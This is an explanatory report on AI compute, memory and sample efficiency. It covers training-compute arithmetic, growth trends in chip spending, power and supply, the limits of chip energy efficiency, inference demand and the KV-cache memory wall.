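# Whether compute and memory limits on AI agents will fade, and when sample efficiency still matters

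## What do compute, memory and sample efficiency mean for a learning agent?

A learning agent receives observations, chooses actions and changes its behaviour according to what happens next. Examples include programs that play video games, robots that practise a grip and language models that learn to repair software. Every learning agent is limited by how much it can compute, how much it can remember and how much experience it can get. Decades of progress in computer chips have made computing and storage vastly cheaper. Experience has not become so much easier to get, since a robot that needs an hour of practice still needs that hour when its chip is a hundred times faster.

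Whether the limits on compute and memory will fade, leaving experience as the scarce resource, depends on how the three interact. An agent can often use more of one to save another. The terms for these tradeoffs are easy to confuse, especially "efficiency".

### The agent loop

The standard model of a learning agent comes from reinforcement learning (RL), the study of learning by trial and error from rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that keeps an internal state z, a running summary of what it has seen. At step t, a rule called the policy, π, maps the state to an action, aₜ = π(zₜ). The environment, which is everything outside the agent, returns an observation oₜ₊₁, and the agent updates its state to zₜ₊₁ = SU(zₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁), where SU stands for "state update". A slower process changes the policy itself. In most modern agents the policy is a neural network, a long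 chain of multiplications and additions whose results depend on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Learning adjusts these numbers to make better-rewarded actions more likely.

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that forecasts tomorrow's electricity price. Its observations include the current price, the weather and the state of the power plants. Its action is the forecast, and its reward is the negative squared error. The agent also has reason to adjust its weights slightly after each new price.

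This loop uses all three resources. Every turn takes compute to build the state, produce an action, store the experience and learn from it (Orenstein, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*). The agent's memory is in several places. Its parameters hold what it has learned over its whole life. The state is its working memory; for a language model, this is mainly the context window, the text the model can refer back to while it works. Many agents also store past experience.

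A sample is one unit of experience, and the unit depends on the agent. For a language model in training, it is usually a token (a word or piece of a word). For a game-playing program, it is one step in the game, and for a software-repair agent, it may be a whole attempt to fix a bug. The electricity forecaster gets one new price a day, so it collects about 3,650 samples in ten years, however fast its chips are.

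Training changes a model's parameters, while running the trained model, called inference, does not. Developers of today's language models mostly train a model, freeze its parameters and then deploy it. A frozen model can still use a fact in its context window, but it loses the fact when the window empties. An agent that keeps adjusting its parameters while in use, like the electricity forecaster, does continual learning.

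### Counting compute

Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines the compute of a training run as all the arithmetic performed during the run. This total differs from a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second.

For language models a simple rule gives the amount. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, then

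training compute ≈ 6 × N × D.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives the factor of six as follows. To process one token, the network uses each of its N parameters in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. To learn from the token, the training program then works backward through the network to compute how each parameter should change. This backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, or 4N, so the total is 6N per token.

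Qwen3-8B is an open model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 36 trillion tokens. The rule puts its training compute at 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *ÜberWeb* (2026) gives the same figure. A single chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would take about 55 years to do this, so developers spread such runs over many chips. Running the trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes 2N, or 16 billion, FLOP per token. The model would have to process about 108 trillion tokens to use as much compute as its training did.

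The rule is an approximation for dense models, which use every parameter for every token. It leaves out the compute needed to relate each token to earlier ones in the context, which grows with the length of the text. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) includes a fuller count for Llama 2 7B, which has a context of 4,096 tokens. The fuller count is 1.12 times the rule's figure.

Mixture-of-experts models depart from it further because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so N must count only the active ones. Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than training Qwen3-8B took, although Trinity Large has fifty times as many parameters. A model can therefore need more memory without needing more compute.

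Reinforcement learning takes extra compute because the model must generate the attempts it learns from. For a model with N parameters, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts 2N floating-point operations per token to generate an attempt and 6N to train on it. The total is 8N per token, or 10N if a reference copy of the model also evaluates the attempt.

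### Memory and capacity

Training a model takes more memory than running it. In *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*, Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) divide training memory into three parts: the weights, the optimizer states (running averages kept for each parameter) and the activations (intermediate results reused in the backward pass). With Adam, the usual training algorithm, training takes about 18 bytes per parameter, not counting activations. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 144 gigabytes, compared with 16 for its weights alone at two bytes each. Schmidt and colleagues find that limits on the chip's memory, rather than on arithmetic, often stop people from adapting a large model.

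An agent's capacity is the amount it can store and represent, which is different from the number of bytes it occupies. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training small language models on random sequences. Such data have no patterns to learn, so a model can lower its error only by memorising. The amount memorised rose with the size of the dataset and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical precision of the weights raised the figure only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the added bytes did not increase capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter, because an earlier experiment with artificial facts had found about 2.

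At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorise about 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues mention a real model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which fill about 7 terabytes, or roughly two thousand times that capacity. Good compression would make the text several times smaller, but it would still be far too large to memorise. The model has to keep what recurs and discard most details. Models did roughly this in the experiments with real text. They memorised until their capacity was full, then memorised less of the particular text as they learned reusable patterns.

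An agent with more capacity than its problem needs is over-parameterised, and one with less is capacity-limited. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the difference with their forecaster. Suppose that there are two seasons, each with its own pattern of electricity prices, and that neither pattern ever changes. A large network learns both patterns, its parameters settle, and it can stop learning. A small network has room for only one, so it does best to relearn each season's pattern when that season returns. The small agent can therefore never stop learning, even though the patterns stay the same, and each relearning requires new days of data.

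The labels depend on both the agent and the problem, so the same network can be over-parameterised for a board game and far too small for a city. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) point out in *The World Is Bigger!* that in the usual RL set-up, a designer can enlarge an agent until it is larger than its environment. According to the big world hypothesis, this is impossible for many real problems, because the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it.

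### Two kinds of efficiency

A learner is more sample efficient if it needs fewer samples to reach a given level of performance. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (2021) defines sample efficiency as 1/S, where S is the number of samples an algorithm needs to reach a fixed score on a fixed task. Comparing sample counts at a fixed score is easier to interpret than comparing scores, because twice the points in a video game may not mean twice the skill.

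Compute efficiency is defined the same way, with FLOP in place of samples. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tracks the least training compute any model has used to reach a given score on MMLU-Pro, a language-model benchmark.

A learner that needs fewer samples can need more compute. For example, two learners might each have to teach a robot arm to open a door nine times out of ten. Learner A makes a quick update that takes little compute after each attempt, and needs a million attempts. Learner B studies each attempt at length, replaying variations of it in a model of the door, and needs ten thousand attempts. Each attempt takes one minute, and the computer performs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.

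| | Learner A | Learner B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts needed | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Compute per attempt | 10¹² FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP |
| Total compute | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP |
| Computing time | 2.8 hours | 28 hours |
| Practice time on one robot | 694 days | 7 days |

B is a hundred times more sample-efficient and A is ten times more compute-efficient. If a fast simulator can stand in for the door, attempts cost almost nothing and A is the better choice. With one real robot, B finishes almost two years earlier. A computer a hundred times faster would cut B's computing time to 17 minutes and leave A's practice time where it was. (A hundred robots would bring A's practice down to a week, for anyone who can pay for a hundred robots.)

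Real methods show the same split between sample efficiency and compute. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) presents a training method for software-repair agents that tests alternative moves in copies of the software environment. It is more sample-efficient than the plain method when measured by fresh attempts, but that count leaves out the work on the copies. A full training run took 321 hours of chip time, including 133 for the copies, against 188 for the plain method. The new method still did better with equal compute. After about 40 hours on the same eight-chip machine, it solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, compared with 36.7% for an extended run of the plain method.

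The conventional view is that language models learn more from a given amount of text when they read it byte by byte, and more from a given amount of compute when they read it in larger tokens. Longer training runs in *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026) suggest that the byte-level advantage may shrink once text is plentiful.

The most common way to learn from fewer samples is to use a replay buffer. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it, the agent saves each step as a record of the state, the action, the reward, the next state and whether the episode ended. It then draws random batches of old records for further updates, whereas a simpler agent learns from each step once and discards it. The number of updates per new step is called the replay ratio. According to *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025), ratios of four or more are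 now common among the best agents, and much higher ones can improve sample efficiency dramatically. In exchange, the buffer takes up memory and each repeated update takes compute.

An agent can also do less computation per second of play and make up for it by playing more. Orenstein and colleagues let an Atari-playing agent hold an action for longer before deciding again, and penalized it for each decision. It averaged 3.6 decisions per second of play, compared with 12 for the standard agent. Both had a budget of 40 million decisions, so the agent that decided less often got about three times as much play from the same compute, and it scored higher in 75% of the games. Game frames take very few resources to generate, so this tradeoff is worthwhile on an emulator, but it may not be on a robot.

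### Where learning starts

Training from scratch starts with random weights. Pretraining means training a model on broad data before the task of interest. Language models are usually pretrained to predict the next token in enormous amounts of text. Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model with a comparatively small dataset. Schmidt and colleagues note that pretraining takes most of the total compute.

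Some agents do very well from scratch. AlphaZero learned board games from self-play alone, without the human games that its predecessor AlphaGo first imitated. Shen and colleagues argue that the same approach is not yet practical for reasoning in language models, because a random network would almost never earn a reward. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a network that picks tokens at random has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of producing a particular ten-token answer, and it has no reward to learn from until it succeeds.

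Pretraining also complicates the counting of samples. A model that masters a new task from a few hundred examples looks extremely sample-efficient, but it may have read trillions of tokens beforehand. Someone who already has the model can leave those tokens out of the count, but a comparison of its learning ability with a newborn animal's has to include them.

An agent that keeps learning must repeatedly choose a starting point for its training. In one version of the electricity example, the forecaster trains a new network from scratch every month on the last twelve months of data. Kumar and colleagues call this probably wasteful, since it discards the computation of earlier months and all data older than a year. But starting from scratch also avoids the loss of plasticity, the ability to learn new things, that can occur when a network keeps training.

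Three questions follow. Will better hardware lift the limits on compute and memory, or will demand keep pace with supply? How far can compute replace samples? Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues for methods that improve as compute grows. Finally, does an agent's starting point affect only the resources it needs for later learning, or also what it can learn?

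## How fast is computing power for AI growing, and how long can it go on?

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chips have improved much more slowly. Most of the growth has come from developers spending more on each training run, and they can't keep multiplying that spending forever.

The rates below are from *Trends in AI*, a November 2026 dashboard by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI. The last column shows how many years a thousandfold increase takes, calculated as ln 1000 / ln g, where g is the yearly growth factor.

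| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of the largest training runs | 5× | 4.3 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 5.5 |
| Computing power of newly sold AI chips | 2.5× | 7.5 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 17 |

The compute of a training run is the money spent on it times the compute that each dollar buys. Spending grows 3.5-fold a year and compute per dollar 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 5.2, close to the fivefold yearly growth in compute. On a logarithmic scale, spending accounts for about three quarters of this growth and better chips for the rest. A developer who follows the trend for 4.3 years gets a thousand times the compute by spending about 200 times as much on chips that provide five or six times as much compute per dollar. Someone with a fixed budget, such as a university laboratory or the maker of a household robot, benefits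 only from better chips and needs about 17 years to get the same increase.

The thousandfold gain could take anywhere from 14 to 22 years, because the 90% confidence interval for the 1.49× runs from 36% to 66% a year. To get the 1.49×, Epoch AI divided the combined peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the dollars spent on them. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

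The measure doesn't count the speed developers have also gained by using less precise numbers, which let a chip do more operations per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* describes the easy gains from this as mostly gone, since common number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

Spending used to grow more slowly. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown 2.4× a year since 2016.

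### What could slow the growth

Money is the most obvious limit. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its compute spending is growing 4× a year. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $640 billion a year, and a third to over $2.5 trillion. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which build the data centers, would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

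Training compute has also grown because runs last longer. Their duration has risen about 1.4× a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects it to stop rising at around nine months, which developers would reach in about 2027. In a longer run, a developer keeps using ageing chips and methods, and a rival who starts later with better ones can overtake it. If runs stopped getting longer, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year (5 / 1.4), and a thousandfold increase would take 5.4 years.

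Even 3.6× a year is faster than the supply of chips is growing. Epoch AI estimates that installed AI computing power has risen about 3.3× a year since 2022. New sales have grown only 2.5× a year since 2024, compared with roughly 6× in 2023, and Epoch AI sees weak signs of further slowing. If sales keep growing at 2.5×, growth in the installed total will gradually fall to the same rate. The largest training run would then need a share of the world's AI chips that doubles about every two years. Epoch AI points out in *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* that this cannot go on indefinitely. It can continue for a while because the leading labs do not yet use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025.

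Chip production is hard to expand because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC, mainly in Taiwan, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. In late 2025, the tightest constraint may have been the supply of high-bandwidth memory.

The power AI chips use rises roughly in line with spending on them. Computation per watt and per dollar have improved at about the same rate, so a dollar's worth of chips draws about as much power as it did before.

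Finally, larger projects take longer to build. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between the decision to build and the finished system. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A data center takes one to two years, a very large power plant two to three, and a new chip factory four to five. Investors who want to see the returns on one stage before paying for the next have to wait longer each time. OpenAI then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2× a year. At that rate, a trillion-dollar cluster would be possible around 2030, but accounting for the longer lead times moved the estimate to 2035.

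### Growth to 2030, or a slowdown after 2028?

In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing 4× a year until 2030. It concluded that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then, 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. It estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
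| Power at one site (1 to 5 gigawatts) | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites (2 to 45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays between steps that must run in sequence | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch found that power is the constraint most likely to limit growth first. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2022 and is a common unit for measuring data centers. Including cooling and other equipment, each chip needed about 1,700 watts, for a total of 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger. Epoch expected more efficient chips to reduce the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2 and longer runs by a factor of 3. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much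 power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts. The United States has about 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity, so the difficulty is mostly in delivering 6 gigawatts to one place.

Epoch left open whether developers would pay for all this, and the case for a slowdown after 2028 depends on the answer. Suppose a leading training system costs $25 billion in 2026 and the price rises 2.35× a year. The 2028 system costs about $140 billion, which the richest companies might be able to afford. The 2030 system costs more than $750 billion, which they probably could not afford unless AI were earning far more by then. If spending levels off, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. On these assumptions, the computing power of training systems rises about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028. At 1.4× a year, the next 2,000-fold increase takes until about 2050, or 2047 at the newer rate of 1.49×.

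Some of these assumptions are too pessimistic. Nvidia's profit margins could shrink, which would give a one-time saving worth at most nearly three years of chip progress. Spending might also grow by 10% a year instead of staying flat, which would move the date to the mid-2040s. But chip makers pay for research out of sales, so flat spending could also slow chip improvement.

So far, the evidence supports Epoch's forecast. Training compute has grown 5× a year, faster than the 4× in its scenario. In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, then the largest known, had a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record power capacity for a single site doubles every ten months. At that pace, a 6-gigawatt site would open in mid-2028. Epoch now considers power less of a bottleneck than many people think.

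Construction has also been faster than the lead-time forecast implied. In 2025, Epoch AI expected Meta's Hyperion site in late 2029 or 2030, but its 2026 update lists the site for January 2028, with the computing power of 3.7 million H100s. OpenAI's spending on compute is growing 3× a year rather than 2.2×.

The evidence for growth beyond 2028 is weaker. The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and that trend would reach about 5 million H100 equivalents by January 2028. Hyperion, the largest site on the list, falls short of this. It also has only a quarter of the roughly 15 million that the slowdown case assumes for a 2028 training system, although a developer could link several sites. Training Grok 4, the largest known run as of mid-2026, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 400 times larger, would take another 3.7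 years of growth at the full rate of fivefold a year.

Developers are already building much of the computing capacity needed for growth to 2028. Whether they continue at the same pace will depend mainly on how much money AI brings in.

### How efficient can chips become?

Even with unlimited money, physics restricts how much computation a joule of energy can support. Landauer's principle gives a lower bound on the energy a circuit must release as heat when it erases one bit:

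E ≥ k T ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature in kelvin. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for one 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times as much. An operation erases many bits, but most of the gap comes from the way real circuits work.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far ordinary chips could close the gap. CMOS is the transistor technology of nearly all current processors. The estimate adds the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

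energy per operation = Q × S + C × L × W × V².

Q is the energy lost per switch, and S is the number of switches per operation. C is the wires' capacitance per metre, L their average length, W the number of wires charged and V the voltage.

A transistor that held its bit with only the Landauer energy would make constant errors, so reliable storage needs perhaps 10 to 100 times more. Ho and colleagues allow 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. They estimate the number of switches from a 4-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors. About a tenth of these switch at a time, so their minimum is 30. They set the maximum at 3,000 to allow for control circuits and other overhead.

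Sampling all the quantities from such ranges gave a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Converted to 16-bit operations, this is about 200 times the efficiency of an H100, with a one-standard-deviation range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times. If efficiency kept rising 40% a year, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100, in the late 2030s.

The ceiling applies to digital chips that lose their stored energy as heat each time they switch and that keep memory separate from arithmetic. Reversible circuits recover much of that energy and could in principle exceed the ceiling, but they would require a very different kind of chip.

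Energy also limits how cheap computing can become. According to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, and running it for five years costs about $3,000. Even if the chip were free, computing on it would be only 11 times cheaper. Any further saving would have to come from cheaper electricity or more efficient chips.

### A trillion parameters on 20 watts

In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Richard Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed discussed their new company Oak Lab's goal of building an agent with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power of a human brain. Javed called this impossible with current technology because just storing the parameters would probably take more than 20 watts. Both expect better hardware to help. Sutton assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, a hundredfold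 gain in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts today would then need 20.

Measured progress is slower. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for graphics chips over about 15 years.

| Rate of improvement | Gain in ten years | Power needed, starting from 2,000 watts | Years to a hundredfold gain |
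|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 18 months | 102× | 20 watts | 10 |
| 40% a year | 29× | 69 watts | 14 |
| Doubling every 2.7 years | 13× | 153 watts | 18 |

Epoch AI repeats the 40% figure in its November 2026 overview of AI chips but also gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, or only 29% a year. In its example, Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, a gain of 32% a year. Sutton's doubling time of 18 months matches the rate that computers achieved between 1946 and 2000. A hundredfold gain is within the central estimate of the CMOS limit, but it would take 14 to 18 years on recent trends.

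The starting point of 2,000 watts is the more doubtful assumption. About two current AI chips draw that much, and neither Sutton nor Javed describes a working system at that power. Training an agent with a trillion parameters using Adam, the standard method, takes 18 terabytes of memory, at 18 bytes per parameter. That would not fit in a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, which has 13.4 terabytes of fast memory, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). At around 1,000 watts per chip, the rack draws some 70 kilowatts.

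A power target also means little without a speed. Fetching one bit from ordinary memory takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, so reading a trillion 4-bit parameters once takes about 20 joules. A 20-watt agent could read all its parameters once a second, with no energy left for arithmetic or learning. If it read only 3% of them at each step, as some mixture-of-experts models do, it could take about 30 steps a second. Javed argues that the right algorithm would already need less than 2,000 watts, and meeting the target depends more on finding such an algorithm than on ten years of better chips.

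### Why more supply can leave compute scarce

Even as compute gets cheaper and more plentiful, it stays scarce if demand grows faster than supply. In May 2026, Epoch AI compared supply and demand for inference. To estimate supply, it modelled how many tokens per second the world's Blackwell chips could generate with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, but only 500 million with 128,000 tokens, as in long programming sessions. Capacity was growing 3.4× a year.

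Demand is harder to measure. The number of tokens Google processes had grown about tenfold in a year, and so had an outside estimate for all providers. Epoch estimated that programmers' demand could reach 200 million to 4 billion tokens per second if every programmer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as people do at companies such as Apple and Meta. There might already be too few chips to meet that demand if requests are long. If they are short, capacity could be as much as 100 times demand, but that surplus would disappear in a little over four years if demand grew tenfold a year and capacity 3.4×.

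The tenfold figure is the weak part of this comparison. Token counts combine large and small models, and some of the growth comes from falling prices and free features such as search summaries. If users move to smaller models, the same chips can serve many more tokens. But greater efficiency also increases demand by making it worthwhile to automate tasks that were previously too expensive.

AI at a fixed level of ability therefore becomes abundant. According to Epoch AI, the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. At the same time, the largest models can become more expensive as buyers with the most valuable work compete for them. Anthropic has already cut usage quotas at peak hours.

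Supply has since grown faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6× in a year, although raw computing power had grown only 2.6×. If demand grew tenfold a year, the ratio of demand to capacity would still more than double every year.

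## Is memory keeping up with computing power?

On individual AI chips, memory has lagged behind arithmetic for more than a decade. Across all the world's AI hardware, memory bandwidth has recently grown faster than computing power, because buyers have paid for chips with more memory. Even so, memory was scarce and expensive in 2026.

Memory can limit an agent in three ways. Capacity is the number of bytes that fit in the fast memory beside the chip, and it determines how large a model and how long a text the chip can handle. Bandwidth is the number of bytes the chip can fetch from that memory each second, and it largely determines how fast the agent can write. The third limit is how much of its past experience the agent can find and act on. Better chips raise capacity and bandwidth directly but do much less for the third limit, because an agent can have a complete record of its past on disk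 and still repeat an earlier mistake.

### Why generating text depends on bandwidth

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the first, prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches each weight from memory and uses it for thousands of tokens, so the speed of arithmetic usually sets the pace. In the second, decoding, the model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025), in *Scaling the Memory Wall*, describe the steps for each new token:

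1. The chip fetches the model's weights from its high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor.
2. It fetches the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for all the earlier tokens.
3. It compares the new token with the earlier ones and computes the next token.
4. It adds the new token's results to the cache, which makes the next fetch slightly longer.

Fetching a model's weights takes far longer than the arithmetic. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, occupies 35 gigabytes (GB) at four bits per weight. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, Nvidia's B200 chip fetches 8 terabytes per second and performs 9 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per second. It therefore needs 4.4 milliseconds to fetch the weights once, but only 0.016 milliseconds to perform the 140 billion operations for one token. With a single user, the chip's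 arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

Operators reduce this waste by batching, which means serving many users at once and using each fetched weight for all of them. With about 280 users, the arithmetic would take as long as fetching the weights. But each conversation needs its own KV cache, which takes up both memory bandwidth and capacity.

### How large the KV cache grows

For every earlier token, each layer of the network stores two lists of numbers. The key helps the model judge how relevant the token is, and the value holds the information it contributes. Without this cache, the model would have to recompute the keys and values for the entire text at every step, so the cache saves compute by using memory. Its size is

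bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens.

For each token, the cache stores a key and a value for every KV head in every layer. Each key or value is a list of numbers, and the head dimension is the length of that list. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 KV heads per layer and a head dimension of 128. At two bytes per number, each token adds 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 megabytes, where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A million tokens take about 330 GB. Nvidia's B300 has 268 GB of usable memory, so it could not hold the cache for one such conversation, even without the model's weights.

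Agents do work with texts this long. *Heterogeneous Computing* (Zhao and Liu, 2026) reports that a coding agent's context can quickly reach 300,000 tokens and sometimes exceeds a million. Each file the agent opens and each test result it reads stays in the context for later steps.

Long contexts also prevent batching. A B200 holding 35 GB of weights has 145 GB left for caches, which is enough for 55 conversations of 8,000 tokens but only one of 300,000. An operator can add chips to get more memory, but most of their arithmetic units will sit idle too. Zhao and Liu point out that the usual measures of chip performance don't capture this problem, because a shortage of memory capacity can leave both the arithmetic units and the memory connection underused.

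Newer designs shrink the cache considerably. Llama 3 70B already uses grouped-query attention, in which 64 attention heads share 8 sets of keys and values. Multi-head latent attention, introduced by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, stores one compressed list per layer and reconstructs the keys and values from it. Storing each number in four bits instead of sixteen makes the cache another four times smaller. The table shows the effect of these changes on an 80-layer model. Its figures for latent attention assume a compressed list of 512 numbers and leave out a small addition for the token's position.

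| Attention design | Bits per number | Cache for a million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for all 64 heads | 16 | 2,620 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 KV heads | 16 | 330 GB |
| Grouped-query, 8 KV heads | 4 | 82 GB |
| Latent, 512 numbers | 16 | 82 GB |
| Latent, 512 numbers | 4 | 20 GB |

The last design needs 128 times less memory than the first, so a million-token conversation fits easily on one chip. But such savings are hard to repeat. Zhao and Liu doubt that precision can fall much below four bits, and expect two bits at best. Some designs replace the growing cache with a fixed-size summary, but as of January 2026 these had not yet been fully proven in large models.

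### Why memory has fallen behind on each chip

Engineers call the gap between arithmetic speed and memory speed the memory wall. From 2012 to 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold (55% a year), while their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold (33% a year), according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026). The comparison uses 64-bit arithmetic, which AI hardly needs. Arithmetic speed has risen even more at low precision, although low-precision numbers also take fewer bytes to fetch.

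Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, conclude that the main obstacles to running language models are memory and the connections between chips. Connections matter because a large model must be spread over many chips, which exchange small messages for every token. By contrast, adding arithmetic capacity is relatively easy.

Capacity is also getting harder to increase. Memory makers used to quadruple the capacity of a single DRAM chip, the building block of both HBM and ordinary computer memory, in three to six years. The latest fourfold gain, from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten years. HBM makers have compensated by stacking more chips, from 4 in 2013 to as many as 16, but taller stacks fail more often in production. If each layer has a 99% chance of working, 92% of eight-layer stacks work but only 85% of sixteen-layer ones.

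Partly for this reason, HBM has become more expensive while arithmetic has become cheaper. The price of HBM rose 35% from 2023 to 2025, both per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth. The price per gigabyte of ordinary DDR4 memory fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. The processor dies, which do the arithmetic, accounted for only 13–14%.

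Then the price of ordinary memory rose too. AI chips used over 90% of the HBM made in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and memory prices jumped in early 2026. HBM and ordinary memory share factory capacity, and HBM needs more silicon per bit. SK Hynix's DDR4 holds 85% more bits in the same area than its HBM3. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a JP Morgan forecast that DRAM prices would be five times their 2024 level by the end of 2026.

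The memory shortage does not look likely to ease soon. HBM prices could more than double in 2027, according to industry sources cited in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* (Han, 2026). By August, manufacturers had completed much of the negotiation over who would get their 2027 output, according to *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply* (Han, 2026). SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030, according to Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix*.

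Memory makers benefit when customers expect a shortage, so their forecasts of one deserve some suspicion. But customers have committed money in expectation of a shortage, signing long-term agreements for more than half of SK Hynix's planned capacity in 2027 and 2028. One of the company's new factories, a $13 billion project, will not open until 2030. Ma and Patterson treat the 2026 price surge as temporary and expect the older pattern to return, with ordinary memory getting cheaper and HBM more expensive.

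### Why total capacity has still grown quickly

Total memory bandwidth has kept growing despite slow progress per chip. Epoch AI estimates that all AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million terabytes per second, and that this total is growing 4.1× a year, compared with about 3.3× for installed computing power. The bandwidth estimate depends on guesses about which versions of each chip customers bought, but when Epoch AI varied these guesses, the growth rate stayed between 4.0× and 4.5×. The estimate counts all chips shipped, some of which may still be in warehouses.

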